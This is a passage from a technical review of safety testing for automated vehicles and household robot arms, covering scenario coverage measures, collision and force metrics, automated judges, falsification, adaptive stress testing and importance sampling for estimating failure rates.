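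- time coverage = (moments that fall within at least one scenario) / (all recorded moments)
- actor coverage = (relevant road users who take part in at least one scenario) / (all relevant road users)
- actor-over-time coverage = the share of each relevant road user's time nearby that falls within a scenario, averaged over all of them

In the motorway data, time coverage was about 75%. In the remaining quarter of the time, no other vehicle did anything that the ten categories describe. Adding a "no leading vehicle" category would have raised time coverage to 100%. Actor coverage was complete for vehicles in the same lane and less than 10 metres ahead. It fell sharply when vehicles to the side or behind also counted as relevant, because only one category allowed for a vehicle that stays behind throughout.

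These measures would suit kitchens well. A tester could film people cooking, mark every moment when a hand comes within the robot's reach, and check how many of those moments match a scenario in the database. Unmatched moments could become new scenarios. But the score is easy to inflate with broad categories. The researchers point out that two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", would cover every moment of any recording. They also don't say what score is high enough.

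Later work has taken the idea in several directions. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) adapts tag coverage to the data that trained a route planner, to measure how many kinds of road context the planner has met. The same count for a robot's training demonstrations would tell testers which situations are new to the robot. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) replaces counting with ratings. It gives scenario-generating tools between 0.10 and 1.00 on six aspects of the ODD, including road types, traffic rules and the presence of pedestrians and cyclists, and averages them:

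Score = 100 × (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*₆) / 6.

A tool with the lowest rating for pedestrians and cyclists and perfect ratings elsewhere would still get 85 out of 100.

Tags and ratings only cover conditions that someone thought of beforehand. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) partly solves this problem by arranging properties of traffic in a tree. Software can then list the combinations of these properties that could occur but that no test drive has recorded, though it still leaves out any property that nobody put in the tree.

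### Who interacts with whom

A grid needs a fixed list of parameters, but the number of people and objects in a scene varies. Mühlenstädt and Bause solve this by turning each traffic scene into a graph. Every road user is a node, and an edge between two of them records that one follows the other, drives beside it or comes towards it. The researchers wrote 18 small patterns by hand, such as a cut-in or a row of four vehicles at a junction, and software searched for them inside the larger graphs. Coverage is then

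*C*(graph) = (road users who belong to at least one matched pattern) / (all road users).

The result was 62% across 17,000 real scenes from six US cities and 2,050 simulated scenes from CARLA. At junctions, the vehicle ahead left the lane in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. Following and overtaking occurred together in 15.2% of real scenes and 1.8% of simulated ones. A tester who relied on those simulations would have had plenty of ordinary traffic but very few of these complicated situations.

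For a kitchen, the edges would have to describe other relations, such as a person reaching for a mug, a mug standing on a shelf or the robot holding a knife. The tester doesn't have to decide in advance how many people or mugs there are. But a graph records distance only coarsely. "The arm passes near the hand" is the same edge at 2 cm and at 20 cm, unless the tester stores the distance with it and compares the distribution of distances separately, as Mühlenstädt and Bause do with speeds and gaps in traffic.

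### Frequency, and situations nobody has seen

All the measures so far give a rare cell the same weight as a common one. If testers know how often each cell occurs, they can add up the frequencies of the cells they have tested:

*C*(frequency) = sum of *p*(*i*) over all tested cells *i*,

where *p*(*i*) is the share of real use that falls in cell *i*. This measures how much of a robot's ordinary life resembles something in the tests. It can look excellent while the tests avoid the danger. Take the earlier contact rates for the mug, 4% with a gap under 10 cm and 0.1% otherwise. If the gap is that small in one fetch in a hundred, a tester who tries only the larger gaps gets a frequency coverage of 99%. The missing 1% of fetches accounts for 29% of all the contacts.

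The formula also requires a complete list of cells. A log of real use can show roughly how incomplete the list is. Suppose a robot has logged 1,000 tasks, a tester has sorted them into kinds, and 40 of the kinds occur exactly once. The chance that the next task is of a kind not yet in the log is about

*P*(new) ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (tasks logged) = 40 / 1,000 = 4%.

This is called the Good–Turing estimate. A task in the log would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 999 if its kind occurs nowhere else in the log, which is true of 40 of the 1,000 tasks. As long as the order of the tasks doesn't matter, the next task is in the same position as one picked at random from the log, so it has about a 4% chance of being a new kind. For a robot that performs 50 tasks a day, that means about two unfamiliar kinds of task every day.

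The estimate assumes that future tasks come from the same source as the logged ones. Testers can't use a log from a developer's test flat to estimate how often a robot will meet new kinds of task in a care home, or any log of ordinary use to predict what an attacker will ask. The result also depends on how finely the tester sorts tasks into kinds. More tasks will be unique if "fetch the blue mug from behind the kettle" is its own kind than if it counts as "fetch a mug".

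Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, show how strong the effect of sorting can be. They trained a neural network to sort three-second scenes from highD into a set number of categories, then added an imaginary category that makes up 0.1% of traffic and has not turned up yet. They simulated many collections of scenes to estimate how many someone must record to be 95% sure of having met every category, including the imaginary one. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after people who buy packets at random until they own every card in a series.

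The number of scenes needed for the data to count as complete was 3,853 with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128, and 35,773 with 253. The researchers had 14,058 scenes, so the same data were complete with 64 categories but not with 128. The rule of three suggests that the number rises because finer sorting creates rarer categories, which take more scenes to encounter. A category that makes up 0.1% of traffic takes about 3,000 scenes to encounter. A category that contains only one of the 9,841 training scenes has an estimated frequency of 0.01%, so encountering it again takes about 30,000.

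A robot maker could therefore report a complete log by merging categories. Roßberg and colleagues know of no reliable way to choose the right number of categories. They also selected their scenes so that keeping the lane and changing it to either side were about equally common. Real drivers mostly keep their lane, so the frequencies in the calculation don't match those on a real motorway.

### When the simulator doesn't deliver the test

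A tester who requests a scenario may not get it. This happens often with world models, neural networks that generate the surroundings as the vehicle drives through them. Someone may ask for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and get a few cars in daylight. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, therefore keep three lists of cells: those the tester requested, those that occurred in the generated runs, and those for which a run provides valid evidence. A run isn't valid if the failure was an artefact of the simulation, such as an emergency stop at a gap in the map, and repeats of one failure count only once. The two main scores are

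*C*(realised) = (requested cells that occurred) / (requested cells)

*C*(valid) = (requested cells with valid evidence) / (requested cells).

In a trial with two driving models and a generator called WorldDreamer, 304 of 360 requested runs were complete and 56 were partial. Longer runs failed more often. With one of the driving models, only 58 of 90 requested 7.5-second runs were complete.

In another trial, selecting events for coverage alone produced mostly artefacts. The researchers had 1,219 dangerous-looking events from a traffic simulator, of which 690 were artefacts. When they picked 100 events to maximise coverage, they got 17 valid failures and 58 artefacts. When they also rewarded risk and realism and penalised artefacts, they got 99 valid failures and no artefacts. The absence of artefacts isn't surprising, since the method penalised them, but it is informative that coverage fell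 only from 24.3% to 22.9%.

Cui, Wu and colleagues also propose a rule for when to stop testing. Testers may stop once valid coverage has almost stopped growing, new types of failure have become rare and the estimated failure rate has settled, provided that there are few artefacts and no required cell is still empty. The companies interviewed by Song and colleagues lack such a rule, but it applies only to the test space that the testers wrote down. Failures can also stop appearing because the generator has stopped producing varied tests.

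Robot testers have the same problem even with an ordinary simulator. In the mug scenario, a VLA model determines the arm's path during the run, so the tester can't fix the gap between the arm and the hand in advance. A tester may place the hand to produce a 7 cm gap, but the arm may swing around it at 20 cm. The run then belongs in the 20 cm cell, and the 7 cm cell is still empty.

### Measures made for robots

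Testers of VLA models have a measure of their own, trajectory coverage, which comes from a 2025 testing tool called VLATest. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, divide the robot's work surface into small regions and calculate

*C*(trajectory) = (regions that the target object occupied in at least one run) / (all regions it could reach).

They calculate it again using only the failed runs, to see whether failures occur all over the table or in one corner. A third score is the share of objects that the robot failed to pick up at least once.

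Trajectory coverage is easy to compute and interpret, but it leaves out nearly everything that makes a mug dangerous, including its contents, its speed and the people around it. It is also a poor measure of how hard the tests were. When Kanwal and colleagues steered their tests towards likely failures, the failure rate of one model, GR00T N1.6, rose from 35.6% to 65.3%, while its trajectory coverage stayed at about 86%.

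The score seems to depend on how capable the robot is. With scenes placed at random, trajectory coverage was between 83% and 86% for three of the models but only 67% for OpenVLA, which failed in 95% of its runs. A likely reason is that a robot that rarely lifts an object moves it through fewer regions. If so, a low score may reflect a weak robot rather than a limited set of tests.

Image embeddings would let testers compare whole scenes without choosing parameters. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, so that similar images get similar lists. If *e*(*x*) is the embedding of a new scene *x*, its distance from the tests is

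*d*(*x*) = the smallest value of ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*s*)‖ over all tested scenes *s*,

and coverage is the share of a reference collection, such as photographs of real kitchens, whose distance stays below a chosen limit. An empty mug and a mug of boiling water can look the same from the side, so their distance is close to zero. A change of lighting alters every pixel and may count as a new scene although the danger is the same. The instruction isn't in the image at all.

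Training can make embeddings insensitive to details that matter. Mühlenstädt and Bause also computed embeddings from their traffic graphs. They made two copies of each graph with slightly different speeds and distances, and trained the network to place the copies close together. This helps it recognise similar traffic, but when a robot arm is near a person's hand, a slight difference in distance can determine whether they touch.

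Testers could also use the internal representation of the robot's own model, the numbers it computes between seeing the scene and choosing an action. They would divide the possible values into *K* cells, much as Roßberg and colleagues sorted traffic scenes, and calculate

*C*(internal) = (cells that at least one run filled) / *K*.

These cells are useful because they separate situations that the model treats as different. Work on driving suggests that such representations contain much of what a tester needs. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) used data from the self-driving company Nuro to train a small network that takes a vehicle's internal sensor representation and identifies which of 68 types of traffic conflict a scene contains. A large vision-language model had labelled most of the training scenes. The small network took about 7 seconds per scene, compared with 69 for the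 large model and at least 10 minutes for a person. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of conflicts it finds, was 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the large model.

That accuracy is good enough for searching a large archive but risky for declaring a category covered. About 18% of the conflicts that the small network reported weren't there. If a tester needs only one example of a rare conflict, one false report is enough for the category to be wrongly counted as covered.

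More seriously, internal cells can hide dangerous gaps in a robot's perception. If the robot's model represents a cup of hot tea and a cup of cold tea in the same way, both fill the same cell, and the tester sees full coverage despite the gap. The cells also change whenever the maker retrains the model, so scores from two versions of a robot aren't comparable. Parameters that people define, such as the temperature of the tea or the distance to a hand, keep their meaning across versions.

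## Measuring how close a run came to harm

A coverage record shows that a run took place in a cell, but not how dangerous the run was. A "no contact" rule gives the same result whether the arm misses the hand by 20 cm or by 2 mm. That is enough to pass or fail a run, but searching for the worst case also requires measuring how close each run came to harm, to choose which of the many harmless runs to vary next.

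*Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) points out that an optimiser cannot identify a better test if the score stays the same. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) gives the example of a car that must keep its speed below 120 for 30 seconds. Two runs may both obey the limit, but their top speeds show which one came closer to breaking it. Graded scores also let testers learn from near misses. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues warn in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) that a safety argument based on accidents alone would rest on a very small sample.

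### Four driving metrics

Suppose a vehicle with speed *v*₁ follows another with speed *v*₂ at a distance *d*. The time to collision is the time until they touch if neither changes speed:

TTC = *d* / (*v*₁ − *v*₂), or infinity if the gap isn't closing.

The required deceleration is the gentlest constant braking that still prevents a collision, assuming the vehicle ahead keeps its speed. Braking at a rate *a* shrinks the gap by (*v*₁ − *v*₂)² / 2*a* before the speeds match. Setting this equal to *d* gives

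*a*(required) = (*v*₁ − *v*₂)² / 2*d*.

The other two metrics also work where paths cross:

- post-encroachment time = (time when the second road user enters the shared area) − (time when the first one left it)
- minimum distance = the smallest value of *d*(*t*) during the run.

In the motorway cut-in from the table of scenario levels, the automated vehicle drives at 110 km/h, the other car at 85 km/h, and the gap is 12 m. The gap closes at 6.9 m/s, so the time to collision is 1.7 seconds, slightly above the common warning threshold of 1.5 seconds reported by Salah, Li and Wang (2026) in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*. The required deceleration is 2.0 m/s², which is mild braking on a dry road, where a car might manage 8 m/s², but impossible on ice that allows only 1.5 m/s². The time to collision does not reflect this difference, because it is the same on both roads.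 Westhofen and colleagues list a metric that does, the required deceleration divided by the available one. It is 0.25 on the dry road and 1.3 on the ice, and at any value of 1 or more, braking alone cannot prevent the crash.

### Where these metrics mislead

Time to collision works best when one vehicle follows another. When two cars miss each other by half a second at a junction, their time to collision is infinite throughout, because a simple prediction never puts them in the same place at the same moment. Post-encroachment time registers the near miss, but only after it has happened, so it can't be used for emergency braking. The delay matters little to a tester who scores finished runs.

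The simple formula is imprecise even in the range where it should work. Salah and colleagues cite a comparison in which its results differed by roughly 20% from those of a method that accounts for each vehicle's shape and heading, even for times below 1.5 seconds.

Assuming constant speed can also underestimate the risk when others brake or accelerate, as *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes. One remedy is to consider every movement that each vehicle could physically make and use the worst case. But in the same paper, a measure built this way stayed high even after both vehicles had stopped, so a search that maximised it might return scenarios in which the vehicles are stationary.

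None of the four metrics includes the severity of a possible collision. With the same one-second time to collision, a crash at 110 km/h would be worse than one at walking pace. Salah and colleagues therefore distinguish how many people are exposed, how soon a collision could happen, how severe it would be, and how long the danger lasts.

Testers also have to reduce a whole run to one score. They can take the lowest time to collision, or add up how long the time to collision stayed below a threshold. The lowest value doesn't show whether the danger lasted a tenth of a second or five seconds, and the total duration doesn't show how far below the threshold the time to collision fell. Westhofen and colleagues see no basis yet for a general recommendation.

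The right metric also depends on the manoeuvre. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) drops time to collision and post-encroachment time when an oncoming car drifts into the vehicle's lane, because the vehicle should then swerve instead of braking. It measures, among other things, how soon the vehicle returns to the middle of its lane. Where it does use post-encroachment time, every collision scores zero, whether it is a scrape or a fatal impact. Ignoring severity in this way is tolerable for cars, but less so for robots that hand things to people.

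### Turning a rule into a margin

Instead of choosing a metric from a list, a tester can write down the safety rule and calculate how far a run was from breaking it. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. It adds "always" and "eventually" to the usual "and", "or" and "not", and applies them to quantities that change over time. For the rule "the arm is always farther than *d*(min) from the hand", the margin is

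ρ = the smallest value of [*d*(*t*) − *d*(min)] during the run.

If the minimum allowed distance is 5 cm, a run whose closest approach is 7 cm has a margin of +2 cm, and one that comes within 3 cm has a margin of −2 cm. The sign shows whether the run kept to the limit, and the size shows by how much it kept to or broke it. *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (2026) gives the rules for calculating the margins of longer formulas. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, "always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. Falsification then becomes a problem of minimising the margin. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it as looking for a starting state and inputs that push the margin below zero.

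Roboticists already use this logic. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) illustrates it with a mobile robot that must always stay within range of a wifi router. The robot's farthest point from the router determines the margin. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) uses the logic to write operating constraints for robots with foundation models.

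Combining rules by taking the smallest margin can hide one of them. Suppose the arm must stay at least 0.05 m from the hand and press on the table with less than 100 N. In one run, the margins are 0.02 m and 40 N. The search uses only the smaller number, 0.02, so its score would not change if the force rose from 60 N to 99 N. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives* calls this the scale problem. Dividing each margin by its limit helps, since both margins become 0.4, but the tester is then deciding how many newtons are as bad as a centimetre.

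Distance and task completion are better reported as separate margins, because a robot that never moves has an excellent distance margin without completing its task. If the tester instead added "and the mug eventually reaches the person" to the distance requirement, a search would count every uncompleted task as a violation.

### Distance, speed and force around a robot arm

The driving formulas are easy to apply to an arm that approaches a hand. If the gripper in the mug scenario moves at 0.25 m/s towards a hand 0.15 m away, the time to contact is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6 seconds and the required deceleration is only 0.21 m/s². This speed is realistic, because *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) gives 250 mm/s as the maximum "reduced speed" in ISO 10218, the current standard for industrial robots.

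Assuming constant speed is a problem for robots too, because in the scenario the person also reaches for the mug. If the hand moves towards the gripper at 0.5 m/s, the gap closes at 0.75 m/s and contact comes after 0.2 seconds. A robot that takes 0.3 seconds to react could stop in time for a still hand, but will touch this one before it starts braking. A tester should therefore calculate the time to contact from the hand's recorded movement.

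If contact does happen, the next thing to measure is how hard it was. ISO's specification *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO/TS 15066) has separate sections on keeping a safe distance and on limiting the force of contact. The contact limits come mainly from experiments at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 parts of the body of 100 healthy adults to find how much pressure causes pain. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain that those tests used slow, sustained pressure. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice as much force. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 adopted these limits unchanged. Hartmann and colleagues report that it also requires companies that install robots for contact with people to measure forces and pressures.

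Zanella and colleagues show how a force limit becomes a speed limit. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which stands for the soft tissue. When the spring is fully compressed, it has absorbed the energy

½ × *m*(R) *m*(H) / (*m*(R) + *m*(H)) × *v*²,

where *m*(R) and *m*(H) are the masses of robot and body part that effectively take part in the impact, and *v* is their closing speed. A spring of stiffness *k* under a force *F* stores *F*² / 2*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *v* gives

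*v*(max) = *F*(max) / √*k* × √(1/*m*(R) + 1/*m*(H)).

For example, with a force limit of 200 N for brief contact, a stiffness of 50,000 N/m, and masses of 4 kg for the robot and 1 kg for the hand, the arm may hit the hand at up to 1 m/s. A hand trapped against the table cannot recoil, so it behaves like an infinitely heavy one, and the maximum speed falls to 0.45 m/s. If the gripper also keeps pressing, the force limit is at most half as high, which lowers the maximum speed to at most 0.22 m/s. The gripper in the mug example moves at 0.25 m/s, so it would pass easily with a free hand but fail if it kept pressing on a trapped one. Zanella and colleagues note that the specification's formula doesn't model the trapped case explicitly. A tester should make "hand resting on the table" a parameter of the scenario.

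Pressure also matters, because the same force hurts more on a smaller area. Halving the contact area halves the speed that the pressure limit allows, so what the robot is holding can completely change the result. The 2025 standard drops the term "collaborative robot" for this reason, since only a particular application, not an arm by itself, can be safe for contact.

These limits are the best available numbers for a household robot, but ISO did not write them for that use. Part 1 of the standard excludes domestic consumer products and service robots for the public, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Part 2 appears to exclude places where "the public or non-working adults have access" (ISO, 2025). Measurements on healthy adults also don't establish what is safe for the child in the tea scenario, and hot tea can burn that child without any contact force.

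### RedVLA's three kinds of safety cost

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures more than distance and force. It adds hazards such as knives and wine bottles to LIBERO's tasks, along with the safety conditions that LIBERO lacks. Each condition starts from a yes/no test φ, which equals 1 if a certain physical event occurs in state *s* under action *a*, and 0 otherwise. *RedVLA* uses φ to define three kinds of cost.

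A single moment can be unsafe, as when the gripper closes on a knife:

*c*(state) = φ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

Events can also become unsafe by accumulating, such as repeated knocks against a bowl:

*c*(cumulative) = 1 if the sum of φ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) over the run exceeds a limit η, and 0 otherwise.

In the third kind, two events are dangerous in a certain order:

*c*(conditional) = 1 if φ(first) is true at some time *t*₁ and φ(second) at a later time *t*₂, and 0 otherwise.

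The researchers also sort hazards by what the robot damages or misuses.

| Hazard category | Example | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Resource damage | The arm knocks over a wine bottle | Single moment |
| Dangerous item misuse | The gripper picks up a knife instead of a bowl | Single moment |
| Robot damage | The arm keeps pressing on the table with more than 100 N | Accumulation |
| Environmental harm | The robot puts metal in the microwave, then closes the door | Order of events |

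Injury to a person isn't one of the four categories. The default force threshold of 100 N applies to objects such as plates and is unrelated to the pain limits for people. The conditional formula, as written, counts a violation if the robot puts a fork in the microwave but takes it out before closing the door. Requiring the first condition to still hold at *t*₂ would fix this.

All three costs are either 0 or 1, but some of them come from applying a threshold to a number that a tester can use directly. A tester can record the peak force instead of whether it exceeded 100 N, and the number of knocks so far instead of whether there were too many. For collisions and grasps, RedVLA's search uses the distance between the gripper and the hazard.

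### Hazards without a distance

Distance isn't a useful measure for the fork and the microwave. A fork 5 cm from the microwave is no more dangerous than one across the room. The danger begins only when a metal fork is inside and the microwave is running. No quantity decreases steadily as the robot approaches this failure, so the search has no gradient to follow.

Testers can still write many semantic hazards as conditions that a simulator can check. Lu, Chen and colleagues did this in *IS-Bench* for 388 risks in 161 household scenarios. Each condition must hold either before or after a particular risky step, called its trigger. For example, the robot must wipe a stained plate before putting an apple on it. If the robot wipes the plate afterwards, the apple is contaminated but the final scene looks fine, so a test that checks only the final state would miss the mistake. About three quarters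 of the risks require a precaution after the risky step, such as turning off the stove after cooking. The models the team tested completed fewer than 40% of the tasks safely.

These checks reliably classify a run as safe or unsafe, but they don't measure how close it came to harm. Testers could instead count how many steps of a dangerous sequence the robot has completed: picking up the fork, putting it in the microwave, closing the door and pressing start. This gives a score from 0 to 4, but a score of 1 contains little information because picking up a fork is also the first step in setting the table. Testers could also repeat each scenario 20 times and use the share of unsafe runs as the score, since a VLA model doesn't always act the same way. This works only where failures are already fairly common. If the true failure rate is 1%, 82% of such batches will contain no failures.

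A third option is to ask a person or a vision-language model to rate the danger, say from 1 to 10. This would restore a graded score if the ratings were reliable. Few studies seem to have measured how well human raters agree on semantic hazards. The available figures, such as those from Jindal and colleagues, mostly compare models with reference answers, which represent only one opinion if people disagree about the scene.

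Testers who measure agreement between raters should correct for chance, because when most runs are harmless, raters will often agree by chance. Suppose two raters each call 5% of runs unsafe and agree on 92% of runs. If they had each picked their 5% at random, they would agree on about 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of runs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16. When one rater calls a run unsafe, the other agrees only a fifth of the time.

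### What a judge's errors do to a failure rate

An automated judge has two error rates. Its sensitivity is the share of unsafe runs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe runs that it passes. If the true failure rate is *p*, the judge reports

*r* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

If a robot fails in 1% of runs, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 9 of the 10 real failures in 1,000 runs, along with about 50 safe runs. It would report a failure rate of 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate, and only about one flagged run in seven would be a real failure. If the robot failed in 50% of runs, the same judge would report 47.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. Judges that work well in red teaming, where failures are common, can therefore be useless for estimating how often a robot fails in ordinary use.

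Solving the formula for *p* corrects the estimate only if the tester knows the error rates very precisely. With a reported rate of 5.9%, a specificity of 96% instead of 95% would put the true rate at 2.2%, and a specificity of 94% would put it below zero. Missed failures also raise the upper bound on the failure rate when the judge flags nothing. If a judge with a sensitivity of 60% flags nothing in 300 runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 / (300 × 0.6) = 1.7%, compared with 1% for a judge that catches every failure.

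The formula also assumes that the judge's errors do not depend on how the tester chose the runs. A search that maximises the judge's score breaks this assumption because it favours scenes that the judge wrongly scores as dangerous. The judge is also likely to miss dangerous runs if it and the robot's planner are similar models. A planner that doesn't recognise a metal rim on a cup may put the cup in the microwave, and a judge with the same weakness will pass the run.

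Giving the judge an easier task reduces these errors. *REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models on 832 questions about physical scenes, each with a known answer. The judge, a language model that never sees the image, only extracts the answer from the response, and a fixed program checks that answer. This works for questions with one right answer, but not for deciding whether a robot carried a knife too carelessly.

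An attack success rate can be meaningless even when the judging is accurate. Lou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model answers incorrectly, but the 13 models got 32.9% of answers wrong on average without any attack. One attack, which alters only selected regions of the image, has an average success rate of 33.0%, and its rate for each model is close to that model's ordinary error rate, so it seems to have had almost no effect. Robot testers need the same comparison, using runs with the hazard present but no attack.

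For robots, a tester can check anything the simulator records, such as contact, force and whether the stove is on, directly from its data, and use a judge only for the rest. People should then review every flagged run and a random sample of the others. In the example with 1,000 runs, reviewing the 59 flagged runs removes the false alarms. The one missed failure is among the other 941, and a random sample of 100 has only about an 11% chance of including it.

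## Choosing the tests most likely to reveal a failure

Running each cell of the mug scenario once would take a week of nonstop testing and still miss most failures that occur in only 4% of runs. Testers can save time by using the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. Most searches of this kind only find failures. Importance sampling can also estimate how often failures would happen in real use, but only if the testers know how often each situation occurs.

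### Falsification

Falsification is an automated search for a concrete scenario in which the system breaks a stated safety rule. It usually works as follows:

1. The tester decides what the search may change, and within which ranges.
2. The simulator runs a first scenario.
3. A program calculates the margin by which the run kept the rule.
4. An optimiser uses the margins so far to propose another scenario.
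5. The cycle repeats until the margin falls below zero or the budget runs out.

The search can also change things that vary during the run, such as the movement of a hand. A continuous movement has infinitely many values, so testers simplify it. A common method, described in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, is to choose values at evenly spaced moments and connect them with straight lines. With three coordinates at each of five moments, a two-second hand movement takes 15 numbers to describe.

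The margin is hard to minimise because it is the smallest of many values, and a tiny change to the scenario can shift the closest approach to a different moment of the run. The same paper gives this as a reason testers use optimisers that need only the scores, not their slopes. Such optimisers can get stuck, so 1,000 runs without a violation don't prove that none exists. Testers can't use the rule of three to bound the failure rate either, because the runs are not a random sample.

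Plain falsification also ignores how likely a scenario is. For the mug scenario, it might return a case where a hand darts into the gripper at the highest speed the tester allowed. Engineers would learn little from that case.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a method that searches for the most likely path to a failure. Lee demonstrated it on a system that prevents aircraft collisions, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars. A learning program, called the agent, controls the vehicle's surroundings and tries to make the vehicle fail.

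Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, describe a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At each time step, the agent chooses how each pedestrian accelerates and how large the errors in the car's sensor readings are. It then receives a reward:

- 0 if the run has reached a failure
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between car and pedestrian) if time has run out without a failure
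- −*M* at every other step, where *M* measures how unusual the agent's choice was.

The agent learns to maximise the total. The large penalty pushes it towards failures, and the distance term rewards it for getting closer to one. Because of *M*, it favours failures that require only ordinary pedestrian behaviour and small sensor errors. The simulator can be a black box, as long as it can restart, advance by one step and report a failure.

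According to Corso and colleagues, the method has two weaknesses. It often finds collisions that the car couldn't have prevented, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car, and it keeps finding the same kind of failure. To address the first weakness, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for judging whether a driver responded properly once a situation became dangerous. The agent got full credit only if the car had broken these rules before the collision. Before this change, the car wasn't at fault in the most common type of collision. Afterwards, it had behaved improperly in every recorded collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. To get more varied failures, they added a reward for paths that differ from those of earlier failures.

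*Dynasto* (2026) also rewards only valid failures, in a simulation where one hostile vehicle shares a two-lane motorway with the vehicle under test. Robot testers would have to write their own rules for deciding when the robot is at fault. For example, a robot arm could be at fault if it kept moving towards a hand already within its stopping distance.

Lee also proposed a version that looks for scenarios in which one system fails and another does not. Robot makers could use it to search for situations that an updated model handles worse than its predecessor.

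### Predicting results before running a test

Rollouts are slow, so testers often train a surrogate, a small model that predicts the result of a rollout from the scenario's parameters. They run a few dozen scenarios, train the surrogate on the results, and use it to predict the results of thousands of scenarios they haven't run. They then run the scenarios with the worst predicted results and retrain the surrogate with the new results included.

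If the surrogate wrongly predicts a failure, the next run exposes the mistake, but if it wrongly predicts that a region is safe, nobody tests there and the mistake remains. Testers therefore need to include some scenarios unlike any they have run, whatever the surrogate predicts.

### From a failure count to a failure rate

All these searches produce many more failures than ordinary use would. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws scenarios from a distribution *q* that favours dangerous ones, and gives each result the weight

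*W*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) / *q*(*x*),

where *P*(*x*) is the probability of scenario *x* in real use. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failures, divided by the number of tests. If *f*(*x*) is the chance that the system fails in scenario *x*, the estimate is on average

sum of *q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*) = sum of *P*(*x*) × *f*(*x*),

which is the failure rate in real use. This works only if *q*(*x*) is above zero wherever a failure is possible.

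Suppose that a hand comes within 5 cm of the arm's path in 1 of 1,000 real tasks. A tester runs 1,000 tests and puts the hand that close in half of them. The arm touches the hand in 40 of those 500 tests and in none of the others. The raw failure rate is 4%. But each test with a close hand has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated rate in use is

40 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.00008, or 8 in 100,000.

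A tester who copied real use would need about 500,000 tests to see 40 failures.

The estimate is only as accurate as the exposure figure. If hands actually come that close in 1 of 100 tasks, each failure has a weight of 0.02 and the rate is 80 in 100,000. Chance variation in the 40 failures makes the estimate uncertain by only about 30% either way. More tests would reduce that uncertainty, but they wouldn't correct an error in the exposure figure.

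The 500 tests without a close hand also limit how far the estimate can be trusted. Each has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2, so a single failure among them would have added 200 in 100,000 to the estimate. By the rule of three, 500 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%, which is 75 times the estimate. The tester therefore has a fairly good estimate of the danger from close hands, but only a loose upper bound on the danger from everything else.

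*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied importance sampling to simulated drives. Most of the surrounding vehicles behave naturally, but at certain moments a neural network makes one of them do something dangerous. The weight of a drive is the product of *P*/*q* over all its steps. If real drivers cut in with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at some moment, and the network makes a vehicle cut in with a probability of 1 in 10, a cut-in multiplies the weight by 0.001.

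Such a network is hard to train because most moments in traffic involve almost no danger. Feng and colleagues discarded these moments, which made up 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment. On a simulated two-lane motorway, their environment raised the crash rate of one driving model from 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.21 × 10⁻³, a factor of about 20,000. The weighted estimate agreed with the one from natural traffic, within the precision of the experiment. It required 91,000 tests on average instead of 190 million, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction in tests is smaller than the increase in crashes, probably because the crashes have unequal weights and a few with large weights can dominate the estimate.

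Later work from the same group tested Autoware, an open-source driving system. *TeraSim* (2025) gave Autoware's planning software perfect information about the surroundings and estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles from about 6,000 simulated drives. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* reports 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the crash rate of human drivers in Michigan.

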